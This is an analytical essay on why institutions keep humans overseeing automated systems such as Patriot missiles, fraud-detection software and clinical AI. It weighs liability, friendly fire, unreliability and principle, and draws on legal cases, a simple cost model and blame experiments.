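# Why Human Oversight of Automation Survives: Liability, Friendly Fire and Principle

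## The question: why institutions keep humans over automated systems

Human oversight is a person's assigned power to approve, monitor, stop or reverse what an automated system does. Armies assign it over missile batteries, hospitals over diagnostic software, airlines over autopilots, and companies over AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on a user's behalf). This oversight can be minimal. For roughly twenty years, a legal mandate required "positive human control" of the US Army's Patriot air and missile defence system, but nobody clearly defined the phrase. John Hawley, a psychologist who had worked with the system for more than 35 years, reported in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that developers and commanders thought little more than "a warm body" at the control station satisfied the rule.

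An institution may pay a person to oversee an automated system in order to reduce mistakes, to have someone answer for them, or to prevent deaths among its own people. It may also believe that a machine should not decide certain things alone. These motives usually lead to the same arrangement, so they are hard to tell apart.

### In the loop, on the loop, and in name only

A person in the loop must approve an action before the system takes it, while a person on the loop watches the system act by itself and can intervene. Patriot has a setting for each. In semi-automatic mode it holds fire until an operator authorises the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds a looser arrangement, "over the loop", in which people set objectives and review results in bulk. Approving each decision gives the tightest control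 but is the slowest, and it becomes rubber-stamping when there are many decisions to approve. The same work argues that approving every action is inherently impossible for an agent that plans and acts across a long task.

Neither label shows how much control the person has. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023), a study of how American and European law treats these arrangements, deliberately uses a definition under which the human need not be effective, because lawmakers regularly put people into automated decisions without making sure they can do the job. Oversight is nominal when a person is formally responsible but lacks the time, information, skill or power to change the outcome. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls much the same thing "fictional human oversight" and proposes to detect it by examining how good reviewers' overrides are, how often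 they escalate a case, and whether they could have changed the result.

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) judge oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. By that measure, a conscientious overseer who never prevents a harm adds nothing, even if the work is well documented. They argue that to intervene, an overseer needs enough understanding to recognise that action is needed and enough control to carry it out. Giving someone responsibility without that agency creates an illusion of control.

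### Why watching a reliable machine is hard

Nominal oversight does not need a cynical designer. Ordinary limits of attention can produce it.

People monitoring a more reliable machine go longer without seeing anything wrong. Hawley describes sustained vigilance as hard, stressful mental work and thinks it unrealistic to expect people to maintain it over long uneventful stretches. Automation often makes the job worse by leaving operators with less to do and more indicators to watch. Operators also become complacent after a long run of correct operation. When something does fail, they notice late and need time to recover "situation awareness", their understanding of what is going on, before they can make a sensible decision. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in practice a fully automated one.

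Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, is a separate problem because it affects people who are paying attention. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a mammography experiment in which radiologists' correct ratings fell from about 80% to between 20% and 46% when the AI's suggestion was wrong. A drop this large is hard to dismiss, though Sánchez treats such findings only as signals because they come from single studies or from designs open to other explanations.

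The evidence on fading skill is more mixed. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an irony of automation, that the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets for the moment when it fails. A Polish study in Sánchez's review seems to bear this out. After doctors began routinely using AI during colonoscopies, the share of their unassisted examinations in which they found an adenoma (a growth that can become cancerous) fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study only compared results before and after, so something else may have changed too. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after AI use, and found no loss of skill. The experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before the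 AI was introduced and in 27.2% after it was removed, a difference well within chance. However, the exposure was fairly short, about 130 AI-assisted examinations per doctor, and the two studies measured different outcomes. Deskilling remains a reasonable worry, but nobody has yet shown how large the effect is.

AI agents combine these difficulties. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out that an agent's user must pursue their own goal while judging the agent's steps, which arrive faster than anyone can review them. Repeated permission requests lead to "approval fatigue", in which people keep approving requests but stop reading them. Their position paper draws on other people's studies, and its central claim, that "oversight degrades the overseer", is stronger than the colonoscopy evidence supports.

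Some of the lax checking is also deliberate. The people interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) checked more or less closely depending on the stakes, the time they had and their confidence in the AI, which is a sensible way to use limited attention. One of them nonetheless reported that their coding skills were "getting rusty". According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), both Anthropic and Perplexity named approval fatigue as a core vulnerability when they responded to a US government consultation. If an institution keeps a check after learning that it is weak, its motives should be judged differently than if it had never noticed.

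### Four explanations

The first explanation is liability and blame. Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm or be punished for it, while blame can also damage careers and reputations. When a human oversees the machine, courts, regulators and newspapers have someone to hold responsible. This can be proper when the person had real authority. But the person can also become what Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", an operator who takes the blame for the failure of a system they barely controlled.

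Fear of harming one's own side is mostly a military matter. Friendly fire, or fratricide, means killing or shooting down one's own or allied forces, and it is common enough to shape policy. *Who Goes There* (1993), an Office of Technology Assessment report to the US Congress, attributed 35 of the 148 American combat deaths in the 1991 Gulf War (24%) to friendly fire. In the same war, missiles from American aircraft killed nine British soldiers in their armoured vehicles, which caused a political row in Britain.

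Fear of friendly fire is ambiguous evidence of an institution's motives. A commander who requires a human check before a missile is launched protects both friendly pilots and the commander's own career. The check may also preserve an alliance, or the confidence of units that would otherwise hesitate to fight near their own air defences. Strict rules against friendly fire therefore do not by themselves show that an institution is protecting itself. It helps to ask whether the institution takes the same care over strangers, such as civilians or a foreign airliner. Even then the inference is imperfect, since many people believe, on moral rather than selfish grounds, that commanders owe more to their own soldiers than to others.

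A plainer explanation is that the machine still makes mistakes and a person catches some of them. Crootof and colleagues distinguish a corrective role, in which the human fixes wrong or ill-fitting outputs, from a resilience role, in which the human takes over when the system breaks down. If this is the reason for oversight, it is temporary, needed only until the system is reliable enough. The practitioners interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) mostly described it this way. They regarded human approval as the current default and widely expected a move to monitoring. One, discussing the energy industry, wanted to build confidence in the system first and then "incrementally release the human".

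The last explanation is the principle that a human should decide, even where the machine is as good or better. Crootof and colleagues set out two versions of the argument from dignity. The strong version holds that an automated decision about something important in a person's life treats that person as an object, and that a human decision-maker shows respect simply by being human. The legal scholar Tal Zarsky, whom they cite, rejects this version as "neo-Luddite". The weaker version holds that the human matters because of what they do, such as hearing an objection or attending to unusual circumstances. It is easier to defend, but a machine that learned to do those things well would weaken the case for the human.

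Job protection fits none of the four explanations. Doctors, lawyers and fighter pilots have all argued for keeping people like themselves in the process, partly out of self-interest. Crootof and colleagues call keeping humans to protect jobs the "warm body" role, though Hawley uses the phrase differently. Job protection benefits the workforce rather than the institution that employs it, so where a profession or union has a say in the rules, its influence is a rival explanation to all four.

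### Introduction, persistence and quality

The claim that institutions keep humans over machines to protect themselves can mean at least three things. It can be about why institutions introduced human oversight, why they still have it, or how good it is. People often offer evidence for one as evidence for another.

Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to detect fraud. Without human involvement, the software flagged claimants, sent questionnaires to mailboxes that people often did not check, and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds if they did not answer. Crootof and colleagues recount that a later audit found 93% of the system's determinations were wrong. After a class-action lawsuit, the state committed to having a human involved in every finding of fraud.

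Unreliability and liability both explain Michigan's decision to add human review, since MIDAS performed dreadfully and the state had been in court over it. A commitment made after litigation can outlast the faults that prompted it, and a more accurate successor to MIDAS would not automatically release the state from its promise. Cases with a human reviewer still had an error rate of 44%, which is far better than 93% but a poor safeguard for someone wrongly accused. Such poor oversight does not prove that the state had a bad motive, since even a well-intended check can fail if nobody maintains it.

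### What each explanation predicts

The motives overlap in ordinary cases, so the useful cases are those in which they would lead to different decisions. Institutional self-protection means acting to spare the organisation or its leaders legal, financial, career or reputational loss. It covers all of the liability explanation and the part of the fear of friendly fire that is about saving careers. The table lists these two separately.

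| Explanation | Where oversight is strictest | What power the human needs | What loosens or ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability and blame | Where the institution or its leaders would pay for the harm | Possibly none; a powerless human will do | Liability moves to someone else, such as the manufacturer |
| Fear of harming one's own side | Where the machine could hit insiders; looser where only outsiders are at risk | Enough to stop an attack on friendly forces | The risk to insiders falls, even if outsiders remain exposed |
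| Unreliability | Where measured error rates are highest, whoever suffers the errors | Enough time, information and authority to correct mistakes | The machine alone does at least as well as the machine with a human |
| Principle | Where the decision is gravest for the person it affects | Real authority to decide, or at least to hear and answer that person | Neither lower error rates nor rising costs; oversight survives at the institution's expense |

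The column on power follows an observation by Crootof and colleagues. A human correcting errors must be able to change the result. One justifying a decision needs insight into how the machine reached it, but not the power to change it. For a "liability sponge", someone who takes on legal responsibility, "mere powerless presence" may be enough.

Some of these predictions distinguish between the explanations better than others. A powerless overseer is evidence against the unreliability explanation only if the institution knows about the weakness and leaves it alone, because lapses of vigilance can make oversight ineffective even when it was set up in good faith. Powerlessness doesn't quite rule out principle either, since the strong version of the dignity argument gives some value to a human's presence alone. The strongest test is what happens to oversight when liability moves, provided that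 the machine did not improve at the same time. If it did, the end of oversight fits the unreliability explanation equally well.

In one defence-surveillance project described in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, national law makes humans responsible for lethal decisions, so they cannot merely monitor the system, however capable the technology becomes. The developer may comply only to protect itself from penalties, even though the legislature may have passed the law on principle.

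### Why official statements are weak evidence

An institution's explanation of why it keeps a human in charge is useful but limited evidence of its motives. An organisation that mainly wanted someone to blame would be unlikely to write this down, because the document would help the next plaintiff. It would instead stress human judgement and accountability, as would an organisation acting on principle. Either could write that "a human remains accountable for every decision".

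Stated purposes are also often vague. For two decades, the Patriot rule required positive human control without a clear definition of the term. Crootof and colleagues suspect that many humans in the loop play a "stand-in role", meaning their presence shows that somebody has done something about automation, whether or not it works. In such cases, the institution may have no single motive that a stated purpose could reveal.

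Institutions can also change their official vocabulary quickly. In December 2026 an American aircraft brought down an American F-16 in the Middle East. The Associated Press article *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026) reports that two days later the Pentagon's chief spokesman announced that the department would replace the term "friendly fire" with "Incorrect Targeting". The announcement does not explain the change, and the military said a full investigation was under way. But anyone tracing attitudes to fratricide through official language would now find the term disappearing while the shootdowns continued.

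Statements deserve more weight when they go against the speaker's interests, as when a company concedes that its own approval prompts are losing their effect. An institution's conduct is generally even better evidence. This includes what it spends on training its overseers, whether it lets them overrule the machine, whom it punishes after an accident, and whether it keeps the overseers once someone else would have to pay.

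## How liability rules reward keeping a human in place

Some laws require organisations to keep a human involved. Crootof and colleagues cite a list of more than forty policies that prescribe human oversight of the algorithms governments use. Older laws can have the same effect by accident. Two international conventions on road traffic, from 1949 and 1968, require every moving vehicle to have a driver able to control it. Only certain professionals may write prescriptions, so when software recommends a drug, a human must still prescribe it.

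An organisation's motives for keeping a human in place are clearer when the law leaves it a choice. Crootof and colleagues identify three ways in which law encourages a human presence without requiring one. A human can spare the organisation heavier regulation, absorb liability when something goes wrong, and make a decision harder to challenge in court. The rules vary considerably in how useful the human has to be.

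### Escaping heavier regulation

In the United States, a company that sells software classed as a medical device must first have it reviewed by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which takes time and money. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that advises health professionals. Among other conditions, the developer must intend professionals to be able to review the basis for a recommendation independently, and not to rely primarily on the software. Crootof and colleagues note that this condition concerns only the developer's intention, and the system need not depend on a human to work. The Duke University team behind Sepsis Watch, which warns hospital staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, worked closely with regulators to make sure it qualified as decision support and not as a diagnostic device.

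Duke clearly took care to stay exempt. It might have kept clinicians involved anyway, since someone still has to examine and treat the patient.

The FDA has since relaxed how much of the decision software must leave to the professional. On 6 January 2026 it softened its position on software that gives a single recommendation instead of several options. The law firm Covington's summary, *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), explains that the agency will use "enforcement discretion", choosing not to apply the device rules, where only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) notes that the agency did not define "clinically appropriate". Three weeks later, the FDA replaced the 6 January document with another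 version of *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026).

A doctor who receives one recommendation can accept or reject it, but no longer has to choose among alternatives. The exemption still requires that the doctor be able to review the reasoning. According to JD Supra's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator*, software for time-critical decisions also remains subject to regulation, and the FDA warns that clinicians are especially likely to over-rely on software when time is short. These limits suggest that the agency wants a doctor who can check the software, not just one who is present.

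European law contains a similar incentive. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing when they significantly affect a person. A company can avoid the restriction by adding a human, but lawyers disagree about how much the human must do. Some scholars read "solely" to mean that even a nominal human is enough. Official guidance requires someone with the authority and competence to change the decision, so a rubber stamp would not be enough. Reuben Binns and Michael Veale, whom Crootof and colleagues cite, see a loophole under either reading. Because Article 22 applies to the final decision, software can sort and score people automatically at earlier stages and leave a human to decide among those who remain.

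### Shielding decisions from challenge

Successful lawsuits against American government algorithms have mostly challenged the procedure the government used to reach a decision. Crootof and colleagues argue that having a human in the process makes such lawsuits harder to win, which gives agencies a strong reason to include one. They use the example of schoolteachers in Houston.

From 2011 to 2016, Houston's school district judged teachers partly by "value-added" scores, which estimate how much a teacher has improved pupils' test results. The district could dismiss teachers based on those scores. Education Week (2017) reports that an outside company calculated the scores with a secret algorithm, so neither the teachers nor the district could check them. In 2014 the teachers' union sued on behalf of nine teachers, arguing that the district had denied them due process, the constitutional right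 to a fair procedure.

The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) treated the use of private algorithms to fire teachers as a new question for courts in its region. Courthouse News reports that the judge refused to dismiss the teachers' claim, which is not a final ruling in their favour, although Crootof and colleagues write that the claim succeeded. The two sides then settled. According to AFT, the national teachers' union, the school district agreed to restrict its use of the algorithmic scores, set up an advisory panel on appraisals that included teachers, and pay $237,000 in legal costs.

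The Houston case is good evidence that an opaque algorithm exposes an agency to lawsuits, but it gives little support to the idea that a human protects the agency. According to the case summary on Midpage, a legal research site, the district argued in its defense that the score was only one factor in dismissal hearings. People were already involved, and the claim went ahead anyway. The union had compared the teachers to air-traffic controllers who lost their jobs over drug tests after the laboratory destroyed their samples. In both cases the accused had no way to check the evidence against them. An official who approves a score without being able to check it does not solve that problem. An official who could explain and correct the score would help, but the district could not provide one without access to the algorithm.

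### Absorbing liability: the moral crumple zone

Crootof and colleagues argue that as long as the law holds a system's human operator liable, designers have a reason to include one, however powerless. Doctors, for example, currently have the final say on diagnoses. If a doctor follows an algorithm's wrong suggestion, the doctor is more likely to be liable than the software's developer, although the law is still unsettled. This discourages developers from building software that diagnoses without a doctor, because they would then be more exposed to liability themselves. The maker of one autonomous eye-disease test carries malpractice insurance for that reason.

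Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, finds the same pattern in public blame. The operator serves as a "moral crumple zone", taking blame that would otherwise damage the machine's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs impact that would otherwise injure the driver.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve had jammed open and was draining cooling water, but the operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so they inferred it from a different tank, which stayed full. The plant's managers had also known for weeks about the clogging that set off the accident but kept the reactor running. Less than two weeks after the meltdown, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident primarily on human error in a front-page headline. A presidential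 commission found deeper causes, but it too wrote that without human failures the accident would have been a minor incident.

Formal rules can also create a crumple zone. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 and the autopilot handed control to the pilots, who pulled the nose up until the wings lost lift and the plane stalled. At the steepest angles the computer rejected the sensor readings and the stall warning stopped, then resumed whenever a pilot began to correct the stall by lowering the nose. All 228 people aboard died. Elish points out that under certification standards, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. Because no certificate covers the handover, the pilot is the only part of the system that can officially fail when an accident arises there.

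A person overseeing an automated system may have no safe choice. In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, Htin gives the example of social workers who use predictive software in child welfare cases. People blame them for ignoring the data if they overrule the software and a tragedy follows, or for bias if they follow it and it discriminates.

Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents, and both press coverage and lawsuits focused on the machine and its manufacturer. Elish suggests this was because the operators had no sign that anything was wrong except patients' complaints of pain, and because the accidents became public only after months of inquiry had traced the fault. Operators are more likely to become crumple zones after a sudden, highly public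 accident in which they could see that something was wrong.

Elish writes about how Americans perceive blame and leaves legal liability aside. She also says that a moral crumple zone can arise by accident, so finding one does not show that an institution put the operator there to take the blame. The institution's later conduct is better evidence. Crootof and colleagues describe the 2017 collision of the destroyer USS *John McCain*, which killed ten sailors. A confusing navigation system had let crew members transfer steering control without realising it. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to installing a modified version of the same system on its destroyers. After sailors complained, it agreed to replace the touchscreens with physical controls, but nobody responsible for developing or deploying the system faced any known consequences.

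### A model of the incentive

A simple model shows how strong the liability incentive can be. Suppose a deployer, the organisation that puts an automated system to use, can either run it alone or pay a human to oversee each decision. Let:

- p be the chance that the machine makes an error, and L the loss from an error
- e be the share of errors that the human catches
- c be the human's cost per decision
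- s0 be the deployer's share of the loss without a human, and s1 its share with one.

The rest of the loss falls on somebody else, such as the overseer, another company or a victim who never receives compensation.

Without a human, the deployer expects to lose pLs0 on each decision. With a human, it pays c, and a fraction 1 − e of the errors still gets through, so its expected cost is c + (1 − e)pLs1. It keeps the human when this is the cheaper arrangement, which means when

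c < pL[s0 − (1 − e)s1].

Suppose the expected loss, pL, is $100 per decision and a human costs $5. The deployer would bear 90% of the loss without a human but only 40% with one. A human who catches no errors (e = 0) still cuts the deployer's expected liability from $90 to $40, so keeping the human saves the deployer $45 per decision after the $5 cost. Even if the human added errors, the total number would have to more than double before the deployer saved money by removing the human.

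Now suppose the law holds the deployer to 90% of the loss with or without a human. The human is then worth $90 multiplied by e to the deployer, who keeps the human only if they catch more than about 5.6% of errors. This is close to the right threshold for society as a whole, which is 5%, because catching that share of errors prevents an expected $5 of harm and the human costs $5.

The right-hand side of the condition equals pL(s0 − s1) + epLs1. The first term is the deployer's gain from shifting liability, and it does not depend on the human's competence. The second is the deployer's gain from the errors the human catches, and it shrinks as s1 falls. Suppose better training would let an overseer who now catches no errors catch half of them, preventing $50 of expected harm per decision. The deployer would save $45 of that if it bore 90% of the loss, but only $20 if it bore 40%. A rule that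 lets an organisation shed liability by adding a human therefore also weakens its reason to make the human effective, so financial incentives alone can produce nominal oversight, even if no one intends it.

These figures are invented, and few deployers could measure their own. The model also treats s1 as fixed, but a court might ask whether the overseer ever had a real chance to intervene. If having a human overseer also spares the deployer a regulatory review, the saving effectively lowers c and makes a useless overseer even more attractive.

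### When the law pushes the human out

The same reasoning can also count against keeping a human in place. Crootof and colleagues observe that where the law does not address the question, speed and cost usually decide it. Trading algorithms act in millionths of a second, so a human who approved each trade would cost the firm its profits. YouTube removed more than 6.1 million videos in the first three months of 2020, about 5.7 million of them through automated flagging. American platforms generally face no liability for taking down lawful content, so in the model s0 is close to zero for a wrongful removal, and a human reviewer would save the platform almost no liability.

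Fiduciary duty, the legal obligation to act in someone else's interest, adds some pressure in the same direction. Company directors owe this duty to shareholders, and an expensive human check may look like a failure to maximise returns. Courts seldom second-guess such business decisions, so the legal threat is weak. Crootof and colleagues think the duty matters more as a respectable excuse for removing people.

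Some organisations also avoid regulation by leaving the human out. The US National Security Agency reportedly limited human review of the communications it collected, on the theory that machine reading was not a "search" under the Constitution. YouTube reportedly automates copyright takedowns partly because a human reviewer would be expected to consider fair use, a complicated legal defence. If these accounts are right, they are evidence that organisations decide whether to involve a human in order to protect themselves. An organisation that wanted a human to decide on principle would be unlikely to remove one to avoid the legal duties that human judgement brings.

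Liability can lead deployers to remove humans when only a machine can meet the legal standard of care. The legal scholars Michael Froomkin and Ian Kerr and the computer scientist Joelle Pineau have argued that once diagnostic software outperforms doctors, courts may treat following it as the standard. A doctor who overruled it and was wrong would then be liable. In the model, this makes the deployer's share of the loss larger with a human (s1) than without one (s0). If those shares were 90% and 40%, the deployer would keep the human only if they caught more than 61% of errors. It would therefore remove an overseer who caught half of them, even though that person prevented $50 of expected harm for $5. Froomkin and colleagues expect doctors to remain in the room but defer increasingly to the software, which would make their oversight nominal. In 2023, Crootof and colleagues considered this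 outcome some way off.

### Why blame shifts best onto outsiders

The example of the useless human depends on s1 being well below s0, and for many overseers it isn't. Employers are usually liable for their employees' negligence at work, a rule called vicarious liability. If a hospital employs the doctor who approves a machine's diagnosis, a patient can often sue the hospital whether the mistake was the doctor's or the machine's. Adding the doctor then shifts little of the loss away from the hospital, so the hospital has a financial reason to keep the doctor only if the doctor catches errors.

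The death of a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 shows the limits of shifting blame onto an employee. A self-driving Uber test car failed to classify the pedestrian correctly, and the safety driver, an Uber employee, was not watching the road. Prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide, while Uber, as Htin reports, reached a civil settlement with the victim's family. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) write in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* that both criminal and civil liability fell on the driver, but this is hard to reconcile with the settlement, in which the company appears to have paid the family.

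An employee can take the criminal guilt, professional punishment and bad headlines for an employer more easily than the damages. The first three matter to an institution, and even more to its leaders, who may fear for their careers. But an organisation that mainly wants to avoid paying damages should prefer an overseer who is not its employee, such as a driver who owns the car, a customer who approves an AI agent's actions, or an independent doctor.

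The maker of a system is often better placed than its deployer to shift the loss in this way. A company that sells diagnostic software to a hospital does not pay the doctor who checks its output, so its own c is close to zero. It gains whenever the doctor's presence reduces its share of the loss, however little the doctor contributes. Tesla is in a similar position when it requires drivers to stay attentive while its software steers. A large hospital might negotiate a contract that returns some of the loss to the developer, but an individual driver lacks the bargaining power to do so.

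Outsiders do not always absorb all the liability either. Courts often judge negligence by the Learned Hand formula, named after an American judge. Someone is negligent if they fail to take a precaution whose burden, B, is less than the probability of harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L. Htin applies this to software that finds tumours by patterns no human can see. A clinician cannot verify its output, so B is effectively infinite and the clinician may not be negligent for failing to do it. The loss then goes back to a company or stays with the patient. Htin would make deployers negligent if they assign a human to oversee a system without designing the job around human limits. In the model, this would keep s1 high unless the overseer had a fair chance of catching errors.

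### Liability as a way of enforcing principle

Fear of liability and belief in human judgement may be compatible explanations for human oversight. A society that wants a human to answer for serious decisions has to enforce this, and making someone liable is an obvious way to do it. The overlap appears in the nine roles that Crootof and colleagues think lawmakers might want a human to play. The last column of the table matches each role to the explanations for oversight.

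| Role | Why the human is there | Closest explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | To fix outputs that are wrong, biased or unsuited to the case | Unreliability |
| Resilience | To take over or stop the system when it fails | Unreliability |
| Justificatory | To give reasons for a decision | Principle, or self-protection if the reasons are a cover |
| Dignitary | To show respect for the person affected | Principle |
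| Accountability | To answer legally or morally for the result | Liability, principle or both |
| Stand-in | To show that somebody has done something about automation | Self-protection |
| Friction | To slow down a process that is dangerously fast | Unreliability |
| Warm body | To preserve a human job | None of the four |
| Interface | To help people use the system | None of the four |

Protecting one's own side, a mostly military concern, does not appear in the list.

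Accountability is the difficult case. Some people fear that officials will hand hard decisions to algorithms to escape responsibility, and a law that keeps a human answerable responds to that fear. The weaker argument from dignity also depends on accountability, since a right to contest a decision is worth little if nobody has to respond. An organisation may obey a principled law only to protect itself, as the defence-surveillance developer might. A bank might likewise add a human reviewer only to avoid liability under Article 22, even though the legal scholar Lee Bygrave traces Europe's restrictions on automated decisions to a concern that they treat people as objects. The bank's fear of liability would then put that principle into effect.

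This objection is largely right, and it limits what some evidence can show. If a company drops its human reviewers as soon as the penalty disappears, we learn that it kept them because of the penalty, but not why lawmakers imposed the penalty. Similarly, oversight that continues at a company's expense may reflect the legislature's principles rather than the company's.

A rule based on principle still differs from one that rewards mere presence in what it demands of the human. Crootof and colleagues accept that a person can fairly be held responsible if they have the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision. A law based on principle should therefore give an organisation credit only for an overseer who meets those conditions. Colorado's law on facial recognition by government agencies comes close, since it requires "meaningful human review" by trained people with the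 authority to alter the decision. A rule that rewards mere presence is much harder to defend as a way of enforcing accountability, because it lets the organisation choose someone who could not have acted differently.

Not every liability rule has a principle behind it. Crootof and colleagues say the law's influence on human oversight is often incidental. Lawmakers often wanted only to prevent injuries or compensate victims, and the incentive to keep a human in place was a side effect.

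### Clear blame or clear explanations

Even when a law demands a capable overseer, the arrangements that give a human real influence can also make it harder to decide who caused a failure. In a paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, Chiodo and colleagues analyse this problem using the oracle machine, an idealised computer from the theory of computation that can pause and ask an outside source a question. In their version the outside source is a human, and what matters is whether the human's answer can change the result.

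They distinguish three arrangements, using a route planner as the example. In "trivial monitoring", the planner offers one route and the driver can only accept or reject it. In an "endpoint action", it offers several and the driver picks one. In an "involved interaction", the planner and the driver work out the route together, and each answer the driver gives about timing, stops or type of road shapes what the planner does next. In technical terms, an endpoint action is a "many-one reduction" of the problem to the human, who is asked one question whose answer is the output. An involved interaction is a "Turing reduction", which allows any number of questions along the way.

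More questions make the process easier to explain, because each one reveals something about what the machine is doing and so helps split one large black box into a chain of smaller ones. But the longer the chain, the harder it is to tell which human or machine step led to the harm. With trivial monitoring, the human only lets the machine run or stops it, so the human's part is easy to identify, but the machine's reasoning remains hidden. Chiodo and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between explaining failures and assigning responsibility for them is unavoidable.

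"Unavoidable" may be too strong. The argument is theoretical and assumes a deterministic machine, so an investigator with complete records could rerun it with one of the human's answers changed and see whether the outcome changed. In practice this would often be inconclusive, because a different early answer would have led to different later questions, and nobody can be sure how the human would have answered those.

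Responsibility is easiest to assign to the human when they do only trivial monitoring, which is also when they have the least influence. An organisation that keeps a human in place to take the blame would therefore do best with the least involved overseer, who is probably also the cheapest.

Chiodo and colleagues suggest that courts borrow from British cases about mesothelioma, a deadly cancer caused by asbestos. Some victims had been exposed to asbestos by several employers, and nobody could tell which exposure had caused the disease. The courts made each employer pay in proportion to the exposure it was responsible for. A similar rule for automated systems would divide the loss according to each party's contribution to the risk. A deployer that had given its overseer no real power would keep most of the liability, and most of the $50 that made the useless human worth employing in the model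 would disappear.

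## Experiments on who gets blamed and what overseers catch

A human overseer can protect an organisation from blame only if people blame the machine's maker or owner less when a human was involved. Researchers have tested this mainly with vignettes, which are short invented cases that participants read and judge. They randomly assign participants to different versions of a case, so if the versions differ only in the human's role, that role explains any difference in blame. Other experiments count how many of a machine's errors its overseers catch.

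### Blame when a human shares control

Awad, Levine and Bonnefon (2020) ran five studies about cars that killed a pedestrian. Most of the cars had two drivers, one to steer and one to monitor and take over if necessary. Either driver could be a human or a machine. Participants rated each driver's blame on a 100-point scale. When a driver was a machine, they rated either the car or the company that designed it, and the two received similar ratings.

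In the version closest to human oversight, the machine stays on course to hit the pedestrian and a human backup fails to intervene. In the first study, with 786 Americans, the machine's rating averaged 57 in this version and 68 when the backup was a second machine. Both cars had two drivers, so the difference does not come simply from spreading blame over more drivers. In the second study, with 779 participants, the machine's rating was 76 in a fully automated car and 60 in a car with a human backup.

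A human backup therefore reduced the machine's blame by roughly a fifth. That is far less than the drop from 90% to 40% in the invented liability figures, though it would still make a useless $5 overseer worth employing. But blame ratings are not shares of damages, and the general public may respond less strongly. A nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans who read mock newspaper reports of such crashes blamed the human only 2.6 points more than the machine, compared with about 17 points in the first two studies. They did not judge a fully automated car, so we cannot tell from their answers how much the human reduced the machine's blame.

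Having a human driver gives the company little protection from blame when only the machine errs. When the human was steering safely and the machine swerved into a pedestrian, participants mostly blamed the machine.

Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues (2024), in *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes*, found that people blamed a human more for an AI's mistake if the human could in theory have taken over, even without the time or ability to do so. In one of their experiments, described in Dinerstein's *The Illusion of Control* (2024), 136 Norwegians read about a self-driving car that swerved into traffic and badly hurt both drivers. Half of them learned that the car had a manual mode, which its owner had chosen not to use. This group condemned the owner more and held the manufacturer less liable. The same pattern appeared with a surgical robot, an AI that read X-rays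 and a stock-picking program.

A manual mode thus helps the manufacturer only to a degree, since participants still held the manufacturer or hospital more liable than the human. Manufacturers may also offer one simply because buyers want it. When the researchers asked 97 Americans to choose between two self-driving cars, most chose the one with a manual mode, even though it cost 10% more and the car drove better by itself.

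Companies may also influence blame through the duties they assign to users. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* reports that people blamed drivers for crashes the drivers could not reasonably have avoided. Participants pointed to the car's manual, which sets out the manufacturer's terms of use. Most of the 250 participants had rarely or never driven such a car, so their views may change with experience.

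In *In the loop, out of sync*, 260 people read about a hospital AI that wrongly ranked a patient as low priority, who then died. They held the nurse about equally responsible whether the nurse had to approve the AI's decisions or only watched and could intervene, and their ratings of the hospital's board were also very similar. A hospital that only wanted someone to blame would therefore have no reason to require the nurse's approval, which is slower. The AI's responsibility rating barely changed even when there was no human overseer, which conflicts with the drop that Awad and colleagues found.

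A second experiment in the same work, with 520 people, varied whether the system responded to the considerations its users thought decisive and whether anyone properly understood it. When these conditions were not met, participants assigned more responsibility to the IT staff and the board, but no less to the nurse.

### Who takes the machine's share

Some studies seem to show machines attracting blame, but they don't contradict Awad and colleagues because they make different comparisons. *Intelligence brings responsibility* found that people held a driver less responsible for a crash when an AI assistant was active than when it was inactive. The effect was medium-sized (d = 0.54, the difference between the two averages divided by the typical spread of the answers). *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* found that people blamed machine drivers slightly more than human drivers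 for their mistakes. Both findings are compatible with a human or machine driver being blamed less when paired with the other than when driving alone.

A machine seems to take less of the blame for a team's mistake than a human colleague would. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with about 1,800 participants, who read about mistakes by a two-member team at a bank, such as discrimination in lending. Participants held a human team member 7 to 14 points more responsible, out of 100, when the other member was an AI than when it was another human (d = 0.24 to 0.71), even when they had to imagine themselves as that person. The studies examined how blame is divided within the team, so they do not show whether the bank itself benefits.

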